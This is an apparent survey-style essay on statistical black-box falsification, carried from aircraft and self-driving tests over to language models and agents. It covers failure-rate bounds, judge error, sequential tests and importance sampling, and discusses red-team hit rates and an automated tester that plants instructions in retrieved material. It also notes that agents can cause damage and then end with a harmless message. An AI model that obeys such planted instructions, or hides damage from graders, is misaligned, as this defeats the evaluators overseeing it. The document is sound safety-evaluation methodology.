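# Statistical black-box falsification of language models and agents, and what it assumes about the test distribution

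## What does it mean to falsify a black-box system?

To falsify an automated system, a tester states a rule and searches for an input that makes the system break it. Such an input is called a counterexample. In black-box falsification, the tester gives the system inputs and observes its outputs, but does not use its code, equations or network weights. A related method, statistical model checking, runs the system many times and estimates, with a stated confidence, the probability that it follows the rule.

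Much of the work on both methods comes from engineers who build cyber-physical systems such as cars, aircraft, robots and planetary rovers, in which software acts on the physical world over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains why these engineers turned to black-box testing. Testing an unfinished system on a real road can be too dangerous. Formal verification, which proves from a mathematical model that no failure is possible, has to consider every possible execution, so it is often infeasible for large systems and generally infeasible for neural networks with millions of weights. Testers therefore run the system in a simulator and disturb it.

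One rule in the survey is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The tester controls the disturbances, such as a gust of wind or an unexpected turn by the other pilot. The simulator turns each sequence of disturbances into a pair of flight paths that either follow the rule or break it. The tester may also have a model, based on expert knowledge or recorded data, of how likely each sequence is in real operation.

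The model of how often each input occurs can be simple. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that detects runways in images. A simulator produced each image from two numbers, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and a pilot could say roughly how often each combination occurs. Nobody can write down a comparable distribution for everything that people may type into a chat window, which causes much of the difficulty in applying these methods to language models.

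### The parts of a test, and three tasks

The *system under test* is the model or agent the tester examines, including settings that affect its behaviour, such as the operator's standing instructions and the temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. The *specification* is the rule the system must follow, such as not helping anyone build a phishing website. A *failure* is an output, or a whole run of actions, that breaks the specification. The *judge* decides whether a failure has occurred. It may be a person or a classifier, and is often another language model.

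Two probability distributions come into it as well. The *test distribution*, D, is the one from which the tester draws inputs. The *deployment distribution* is the one that real use produces. The failure probability is then

p = P[Y fails], where X is an input drawn from D and Y is the system's output for X.

This expression involves two sources of randomness. The input is drawn at random from D, and a language model also samples its words, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. If q(x) is the probability that a fixed prompt x yields a failure, then p is the average of q(x) over D. In the survey's basic set-up, only the disturbances vary, so each sequence of disturbances either always causes a failure or never does, and q is always 0 or 1.

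Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

1. Falsification: find any input x that causes a failure.
2. Most-likely failure analysis: among all the inputs that cause a failure, find the one with the highest probability under D.
3. Failure probability estimation: compute p.

The first task makes no mention of D. The other two have no answer without it.

Moss and colleagues point out that solving the third task almost solves the other two, because estimating p well means building up a picture of the whole set of failures, which includes examples and the most likely example. Solving the first or second task does not solve the third, because falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*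 (2024) gives this drawback as a reason to estimate probabilities instead. For language models, the second task is probably the least natural of the three. Almost any exact string of words is extremely improbable, so a developer learns little from the most likely failing string and more from knowing which *kind* of prompt accounts for most failures.

### What one counterexample proves

If a tester gets a forbidden answer to even one prompt, the tester has shown that the system can fail, whether the prompt came from a random draw, an optimisation program, a hostile forum or a lucky guess.

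The claim that a system never fails can be stated without specifying a distribution of inputs, but black-box testing normally cannot establish it, because the possible inputs are practically endless and the tester has seen only some of them. The tester can instead make the weaker claim that failures are rare, but this requires specifying the distribution of inputs over which they are rare.

A hypothetical model fails on every question about medicine doses that mixes two languages, and on no other prompt. On a general chat service, such questions make up 1 in 1,000,000 inputs, so the failure probability p is 0.000001. At a group of hospitals in a bilingual city, they make up 1 in 100 inputs, so p is 0.01. The failure probability is 10,000 times higher at the hospitals, even though the model and the set of prompts it fails on are the same.

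A tester who draws 1,000 prompts from the general service has about a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure. The same number drawn from the hospitals would contain about ten failures. A run of clean tests on the general service puts an upper limit on the failure rate there, and more tests give a lower limit. The tester can convert this into a limit for the hospitals only by knowing how much more common the dangerous prompts are in their traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, gives a similar warning that seeing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A single failing prompt, however, is equally good evidence for both operators that the model can fail.

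The rule must be one that a single run can break. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which say that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which say that a good event eventually happens. No finite recording can refute the claim that an agent will eventually finish its task, because the agent might still finish later. If the claim includes a deadline, one run that misses it is enough to refute the claim.

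If a model samples its answers, a counterexample also doesn't show how large q(x) is, the probability that the model fails on prompt x. The model may fail on the same prompt nine times in ten or once in a million. The counterexample is valid only if the judge was right about that case, which a person can usually check by reading the transcript.

### From aircraft to chat models and agents

The parts of an aircraft test have counterparts in the testing of language models, though some of them fit loosely.

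| | Aircraft in a simulator | Chat model | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A sequence of disturbances | The conversation up to the user's latest message | A task, plus the files, web pages and tool results that the agent meets |
| What is random | The disturbances | The choice of conversation and the sampling of the answer | The choice of task, the sampling at every step, and whatever the surroundings return |
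| What the judge examines | The flight paths | The answer | The actions as well as the final message |
| Who decides | A formula applied to recorded distances | A person, a classifier or a language model | Fixed checks on tool calls, a language model, or both |

A chat model developer with records of past use can get close to the deployment distribution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sample user messages uniformly from past ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to that point, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A model then grades the replies. Even this sample covers only part of real use, since it excludes, for example, business customers and conversations with file attachments.

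Testing an agent requires an environment for it to act in. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), an automated testing system from Microsoft Research, gives the agent mock tools for email, files, databases and shell commands. The tools record each call and return fixed replies without affecting any real system. A planted marker shows whether the agent obeyed an instruction hidden in material it retrieved. An agent can do damage and then end with a harmless message, so a judge that reads only the last message will miss the damage. OpenAI grades its agents' actions for the same reason.

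The comparison with aircraft is weakest at the judge, which decides whether an output is a failure. A computer can check a 500-foot rule by subtraction, but harm is harder to check. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that attack language models to test them, and 23 of the papers gave no definition of harmfulness. They then applied eight judges from this literature to the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two Llama models made by Meta. The share of answers counted as failures ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One human annotator marked 4.2% of one model's answers as failures and 5.0% of the other's. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, but 39 of the 48 failures the annotator marked were among the 112 answers on which the judges split.

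Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what such errors do to a rate. Suppose that the judge catches a fraction TPR of the true failures and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the acceptable answers. The rate that the tester should expect to measure is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

In one example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge grades 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between the systems.

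When failures are rare, acceptable answers that the judge wrongly flags can make up most of the measured failure rate. If the true rate p is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one acceptable answer in a thousand, the measured rate will be about one in a thousand, almost entirely because of these false flags. A tester who only wants a counterexample can read the flagged transcripts and discard the mistakes, but estimating the failure rate also requires accounting for failures the judge missed.

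### Red-team hit rates and prevalence

Red teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails. Testers often summarise the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Because testers choose which inputs to try, this rate does not necessarily estimate p, even though both measure how often the model fails.

In CART, one language model, the Challenger, writes a test prompt, the Target responds, and a Judge scores the response. The score influences what the system tests next. For most tests after an initial sweep, the system picks among twelve categories of risk by Thompson sampling. If a category has had n tests and f failures, the system draws a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1. It then tests the category with the highest draw, which tends to be one that has already produced failures. This is a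 sensible way to find failures with a limited budget, but it raises the observed failure rate by design. Zhang and colleagues state that their rates describe what the test policy discovers and do not estimate how common failures are in deployment.

Their own figures show how much such a rate can vary. They kept Kimi K2.6 as the Target and used each of seven models as Challenger and as Judge. Across the 49 pairings, the failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. When they replayed stored prompts instead of using a Challenger, the rate ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the Judge. The choice of Challenger, which determines where the test looks for failures, accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the pairings, while the choice of Judge, which grades the responses, accounted for 5.6%.

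Measured success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival attack on 31%. The first attack had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second had a single try. If a system fails on a prompt 1% of the time, it will fail at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The failure probability p is defined for one response per input, so a success rate over many tries can be much higher than p even with the same attack and the same model.

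OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives both a hit rate and a forecast of prevalence for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model broke the company's policy on sexual content in 5.2% of its answers on conversations selected because earlier models had handled them badly. The forecast for a sample of roughly ordinary ChatGPT traffic was 0.07%. The two figures may come from different graders, so the ratio of about seventy is rough, but OpenAI warns that error rates on the selected conversations do not represent average traffic.

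A higher hit rate on hard prompts may not mean that a model fails more often in use. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases, across several OpenAI releases, in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replies to representative conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases. Replies to deliberately difficult prompts predicted it in 7, about what chance would give. Thirteen cases are few, but the result gives little support for inferring a trend in deployment from a trend in red-team scores.

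These objections don't apply to red teaming as a search for failures. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt that use from their criticism and describe it as a kind of existence proof. Representative sampling is poor at finding failures. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, and a one-in-a-million failure would turn up about once in a sample of that size.

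## How many clean tests does it take to bound a failure rate?

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs, a tester needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. For any other small rate, the number of tests is about three divided by the rate. This is the simplest result in statistical model checking, which has four steps:

1. Fix the specification so that every run ends in a clear pass or failure. An agent's runs therefore need a limit on the number of steps.
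2. Draw inputs independently from the test distribution D, and run the system once on each.
3. Have the judge mark every run, and count the failures.
4. Calculate a range for the failure probability p with a stated confidence, or give a verdict on whether p is below a chosen threshold.

Exhaustive model checking instead calculates the probability from a mathematical model of the system's states and the transitions between them. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) points out that the statistical method needs only a system that the tester can run, so it also works on black boxes. But its answer has some chance of being wrong, and high accuracy requires a very large number of runs.

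### A run without failures

If the failure probability is p, one test passes with probability 1 − p, and m independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is about 3/m.

| Claimed upper bound on p | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95% at ten tests a second |
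|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 9.5 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but bounding the failure rate at a level ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The 95% confidence means that a system whose failure rate is worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below the bound. To claim that, an assessor needs some belief about p before testing.

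Even after a long run of clean tests, a large deployment can still produce many failures. If a random sample as large as the 1.3 million conversations of Williams and colleagues contained no failures of a given kind, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about 2.3 in a million. At that rate, a service that gave a billion replies would produce about 2,300 such failures.

### When some tests fail

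Once a test has produced failures, the tester can calculate a lower limit on p as well as an upper one. The Clopper-Pearson interval does this directly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in a fixed number of independent tests. If f of m tests failed, the upper limit is the value of p at which f or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the value at which f or more failures would have a 2.5% chance. Let B(c; a, b) be the point below which a Beta(a, b) random variable falls with probability c. Then

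lower limit = B(0.025; f, m − f + 1)

upper limit = B(0.975; f + 1, m − f).

With 10 failures in 10,000 tests, the observed rate is 0.001 and the interval runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. With 100 failures in 100,000 tests, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 0.00081 and 0.0012. For rare failures, the precision depends mostly on how many failures the tester has seen.

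Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend this interval because it is sound, meaning that it contains the true p at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever p is. The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, isn't sound. After a run with no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point p = 0, however few tests there were.

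A tester can also choose the precision first and then calculate the number of tests. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most e, except with probability a, if

m ≥ ln(2/a) / (2e²).

Hoeffding's formula requires 18,445 runs to estimate a failure rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues report that the Clopper-Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision, and they advise against using Hoeffding's formula for probabilities.

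An estimate with an error of 0.01 is of little use when the failure rate is around 0.001. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes about 184 million runs by Hoeffding's formula, although 30,000 clean tests would be enough to show that p is below 0.0001. A tester who needs an accurate estimate of a very small p, rather than an upper bound, usually turns to rare-event sampling.

These methods count every failure equally. A developer may care more about the average damage per run, such as the money an agent loses. If a single loss can be arbitrarily large, no statistical method can guarantee an interval for the average, because the sample may have missed a rare run with a huge loss. Budde and colleagues simulated a system in which a rare, large outcome dominated the average. With 500 runs, the standard 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

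### Stopping early

If a system fails five of its first ten tests, the tester hardly needs to run another 2,985 to conclude that its failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. Younes and Simmons therefore used a sequential test in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. This kind of test, which the statistician Abraham Wald had developed decades earlier, checks after every run whether the evidence is strong enough to decide.

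The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate p₀ and a higher, unacceptable rate p₁. After m runs with f failures, the tester calculates

R = [p₁^f × (1 − p₁)^(m − f)] / [p₀^f × (1 − p₀)^(m − f)].

R is the probability of the observed results if the failure rate is p₁, divided by their probability if it is p₀. A high R is evidence against the system. Let α be the tolerated chance of rejecting a system whose rate is p₀, and β the tolerated chance of accepting one whose rate is p₁. The tester rejects the system once R reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts it once R falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs another test.

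For example, let p₀ be 0.0005, p₁ be 0.002, and α and β both be 5%. The tester then rejects the system once R reaches 19 and accepts it once R falls to 1/19. Each failure multiplies R by 4, and each clean test multiplies it by about 0.9985. A system with no failures is accepted after 1,961 tests. A system that fails three times within the first 811 tests is rejected. A single failure delays acceptance by about 923 tests.

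A tester could instead run 1,497 tests and accept the system only if all of them are clean. This also limits to 5% the chance of accepting a system with a failure rate of 0.002. But a system with the acceptable rate of 0.0005 would fail at least one test, and so be rejected, about 53% of the time, whereas Wald's test also limits this error.

The rates between p₀ and p₁ form the *indifference region*, where the tester accepts either verdict. A narrower region needs more runs. The two stopping limits are approximate, so the guaranteed bounds on the error rates are slightly higher than the rates the tester chose. In an example from Legay and Delahaye, the tester chooses error rates of 20% and 10%, and the guaranteed bounds are 22.2% and 12.5%. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, however, the actual rates were at most 17.5% and 8.2%.

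Wald's test accounts for repeated checking, but an ordinary confidence interval doesn't. Suppose a system fails exactly 1 time in 1,000, and its developer wants to announce a rate below that. The developer runs 2,995 tests and will make the announcement if all are clean, which has a 5% chance. If there is one failure, the developer continues to 4,742 tests, where one failure in total also gives a 95% upper bound of 0.001. This second chance raises the probability of a false announcement to about 7.6%. A third chance, at 6,294 tests with two failures, raises it to about 9.4%, and it keeps rising with further chances. Each calculation would have been correct if the developer had chosen that number of tests in advance.

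This mistake is common in software for statistical model checking. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Of the ten tools that could keep running until they reached a chosen precision, only two used a provably sound method. Several recalculated an ordinary interval after every run and stopped when it was narrow enough.

A *confidence sequence* fixes the problem by giving an interval after each test, with at least a 95% chance that *all* the intervals contain the true value. The tester can then look at the results at any time, stop for any reason or add more tests. A simple way to build one is to divide the 5% risk among the planned looks, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

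Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct more efficient ones. For results that are either 0 or 1, one of their formulas gives a margin after t tests of

0.85 × √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/a)) / t].

With a = 0.05, the margin after 10,000 tests is about 0.021. Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for only one look at the results, gives 0.014. Howard and colleagues found that their better constructions stay less than twice as wide as the ordinary large-sample interval over a very wide range of sample sizes. That extra width seems modest for a developer who watches results arrive and can't promise to ignore them.

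### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 1 in a million. A common one for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is not unreasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and the software may be only one of many critical systems on board.

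In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a test of such software would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run, on average, for about 10 billion hours before failing. A tester could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

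Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as uncertain and updates a prior belief as results come in. If an observer starts with no useful information and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

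t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more, the observer would need to have seen a billion clean hours already. The only alternative is to start with a strong belief that the program is reliable, which itself needs good evidence.

The argument applies less directly to a chat model. Butler and Finelli were testing flight software that receives ten or more inputs every second, and they assumed that a test takes as long as real use. They made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A developer can also run many copies of a language model at once, so the main obstacle to running three billion tests is cost. But the judge has to grade every answer,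 and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an output often takes longer than producing it.

One response is to design the system so that it doesn't need such extreme reliability from its software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms for when the software fails.

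### Adding evidence from before the test

Testers usually have some evidence before they begin, such as a mathematical check of a safety component or the record of a similar product. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines this evidence with the test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible range of failure rates. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the details of this distribution, which assessors often choose for mathematical convenience. In the conservative method, assessors specify only the beliefs they can justify, and the method calculates the lowest confidence given by any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

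Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied this to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They asked how many miles a car must drive without a fatality before its maker can claim, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. The human rate was about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The classical calculation, with no prior evidence, requires 275 million miles.

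Suppose that the maker is already 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human. Let θ be this prior confidence, ε the fatality rate that the engineers aimed for, and b the rate that the maker wants to claim. After n miles without a fatality, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

The worst prior puts the 90% on cars that only just meet the engineers' target and the other 10% on cars just worse than the claimed rate, which are the hardest to rule out with clean miles.

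The maker starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If the maker starts with 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9 and the test has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. A maker who starts with low confidence can therefore need more miles than the classical test requires.

The method improves on testing alone, but it doesn't overturn the 1993 argument. Strong prior evidence cut the required mileage by a factor of four, whereas aircraft software needed a reduction of many orders of magnitude. A maker who began with 95% confidence would need no road test, so the main task would be justifying that confidence. Zhao and colleagues also show that, with only this kind of prior belief, no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the engineers' original target.

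Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. An AI agent may have a comparable part, such as ordinary code that blocks certain tool calls. Justifying 90% prior confidence in the language model's own behaviour seems much harder. The method is also conservative only for the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each.

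### Assumptions behind the numbers

The calculations above assume independent draws, a fixed system, a correct judge, and a test distribution equal to the one the claim is about. Conservative Bayesian inference can relax some of these assumptions, but only if the calculation explicitly includes doubt about them.

A tester who writes 100 versions of each of 30 questions has 3,000 prompts, but may have little more evidence than 30 independent tests would give. Salako and Zhao study dependence with a model in which λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. A system with a failure rate of 0.001 passes 2,995 independent tests with a probability of 5%. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in clusters, the same system passes with a probability of about 74%. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the one before, so a system with a failure rate of 0.0001 passes a series of any length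 with a probability of 99.99%.

Salako and Zhao also considered an assessor who gives a small probability, such as 5%, to this kind of dependence. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the system first rises and then falls towards zero. It falls because an extremely long clean run may mean that the system is reliable, but may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the judge misses failures. If the assessor can't rule out these other explanations, more tests of the same kind won't help.

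The results apply only to a fixed system, meaning one version of a model with one set of instructions and settings. A repaired model is a new system. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. The developer therefore can't simply add the clean tests from before the repair to those from after it. If the developer trained the new version on the old test prompts, the developer also needs new prompts to test it.

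The bound assumes that the judge is correct. If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 tests with nothing flagged support a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. Younes and Simmons modified Wald's test to allow for wrong verdicts, if the tester knows an upper limit on each kind of error. Suppose a judge misses at most 10% of failures and wrongly flags at most 1 in 1,000 acceptable answers. A system with a failure rate of 0.0005 is then flagged at a rate of at most 0.0015, and one with a failure rate of 0.002 at a rate of at least 0.0018. The modified test can still distinguish the two systems, though it needs more runs. If the judge may wrongly flag 2 in 1,000 acceptable answers, the possible flag rates overlap, and no number of tests is guaranteed to distinguish the systems.

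The judge's records also need to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by interrupting needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, an assessor who tries to interpret the log cautiously can still be dangerously overconfident. The same problem could arise with a language model's log that doesn't distinguish needless refusals from harmful answers.

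A bound for one set of users may not hold for another, as with the general chat service and the bilingual hospitals. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another, but statistical corrections now exist for some differences between environments. The bound also requires the inputs to have a probability distribution. Legay and Delahaye restrict statistical model checking to systems in which every choice is random, which excludes an attacker who deliberately picks the next prompt.

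## How do search and rare-event sampling reach failures that random tests miss?

If a system fails on 3 in 100,000 inputs, a tester who draws 5,000 inputs at random has about an 86% chance of seeing no failure. Search and rare-event sampling make better use of the runs because the tester measures how close each one came to failure and uses the results to choose the next inputs. Falsification aims only to find a failure. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting also estimate how often failures occur, so they have to correct for how the tester chose the inputs.

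### Severity scores

A *severity score* measures how close a run came to failure. In collision tests, engineers often use the miss distance, the smallest gap between the two vehicles during the run. Falsification then becomes an optimisation problem, in which a program changes the disturbances to shrink the gap until the vehicles collide.

Engineers can also derive a score from the rule itself. They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A run's *robustness* is the margin by which it satisfies the formula. Negative robustness means the run broke the rule, so severity rises as robustness falls.

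For the earlier rule about two aircraft, with its limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, let h and v be the two distances at a given moment. The robustness is

the minimum, over all moments, of max(h − 500, v − 100).

The formula takes the larger margin at each moment because either distance is enough to keep the aircraft safe. It then takes the minimum over time because "always" depends on the worst moment. For "eventually", it would take the maximum over time. Suppose that at the worst moment of one run, the aircraft are 520 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically, which gives a robustness of 20. If a slightly stronger gust reduces the horizontal distance to 505 feet, the robustness falls to 5, so stronger gusts are a promising direction for the search. At 490 feet the robustness is −10, and the search has found a counterexample.

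Simulated annealing is one of the simplest search methods. The program makes a random change to the disturbances and runs the simulator again. It keeps any change that lowers the robustness. If a change raises the robustness by Δ, the program keeps it with probability exp(−βΔ), so a larger β means fewer such changes are kept. Keeping some changes that raise the robustness helps the program escape a near miss that no small change can turn into a failure.

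The robustness score can steer the search in the wrong direction. Corso and colleagues point out that variables with large values can dominate the score, so a margin in thousands of feet may hide a margin of a few degrees. Engineers can rescale the variables, or score each one separately and let the program learn which score to pursue.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search for any failure may return an absurd one. Another car can almost always cause a crash by swerving into the tested car's lane at the last moment, however good the tested car is. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game in which a learning program picks a disturbance at each step and collects rewards:

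- At each step before the end, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so failures that need only ordinary disturbances score higher. Suppose one collision needs three gusts with probabilities of 0.1 each, and another needs gusts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.001. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first collision and −9.3 for the second, so the first scores higher. If the bonus is large enough, the program searches first for a failure and then for a more likely one.

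Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't read, so their search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and could return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds. A second version of the search ran ACAS X alongside the older system, TCAS, and looked for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. They reported the results to the ACAS X developers.

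The method depends on the miss distance. Without it, the program is rewarded only for choosing likely disturbances until it finds its first failure, so it may learn to choose ordinary disturbances that never cause one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems with few useful rewards. In a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian, it found failures without using the distance between them, in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods found none.

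### When a search finds nothing

If a million tests drawn at random from the test distribution D produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 3 in a million. This bound relies on each random test having probability p of hitting a failure. A million tests chosen by a search give no such bound, even if none fails, because each test's chance of hitting a failure depends on the score and the earlier tests, and the tester doesn't know that chance.

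For example, one system might never fail while another fails on 1% of inputs, all in a region where the score does not predict failure. A search guided by the score could stay outside that region and find no failures in either system. If the tester drew some runs at random from D, perhaps to start the search, those runs still support the usual bound on the failure rate, but only they count toward its sample size.

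In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, then tested each agent on every starting position from which it had fallen during training. One agent passed all of these tests but still fell from random starting positions, at a rate between 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 180,000.

Testers can also measure how well their tests fill the space of possible inputs, for instance by the size of the largest untested gap. These coverage measures can help them decide when to stop, but they don't give a failure probability either.

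### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs from a *proposal distribution*, G, that produces many failures, and then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. The method follows from the definition of p. If q(x) is the probability that the system fails on input x, then

p = Σ D(x) q(x) = Σ G(x) × [D(x) / G(x)] × q(x),

where the sums run over all inputs. The second expression is the average of [D(x) / G(x)] × q(x) over inputs drawn from G. The tester therefore draws N inputs from G, runs the system once on each, and calculates

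estimate of p = (1/N) × the sum of D(x) / G(x) over the runs that failed.

Each failure is weighted by D(x) / G(x), so a failure on an input that is 20,000 times more common under G than under D counts as 1/20,000 of a failure.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 draws and sees 200 failures with a mean weight of 0.00005. The weights add to 0.01, so the estimated failure rate is 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.00001. If all the weights are equal, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0000088 to 0.0000112. Random testing would need about 25 million runs for the same precision.

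The support of the proposal G, which is the set of inputs x where G(x) is above zero, must include every input that can occur under D and cause a failure. If G never produces some of these inputs, the estimate omits their share of p, however many draws the tester makes.

If each input either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal is D restricted to the failing inputs. Its density on those inputs is D(x) / p, so every draw fails, every weight equals p, and one run would give p exactly. But to build this proposal, the tester would need to know p and every failing input. For systems that behave randomly, Uesato and colleagues show that the ideal proposal is proportional to D(x) × √q(x). If two inputs are equally likely under D, and one fails 1% of the time while the other always fails, this proposal draws the first one-tenth as often as the second.

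### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* approaches the ideal proposal in stages. The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, which starts out as D or close to it, and run the system on them.
2. Keep the most severe runs, usually between 1% and 20% of the total.
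3. Refit the parameters to the inputs that produced those runs, weighting each input by D(x) / G(x).
4. Stop when the cutoff for the most severe runs reaches actual failure. Draw a new sample from the final proposal and calculate the importance sampling estimate.

Suppose the input is a gust whose strength follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when the strength exceeds 4. This happens about once in 32,000 draws. If the tester keeps the top 10% of runs and adjusts only the mean, the mean moves to about 1.75 in the first round, 3.32 in the second and 4.23 in the third. About 59% of draws from the final proposal cause a failure.

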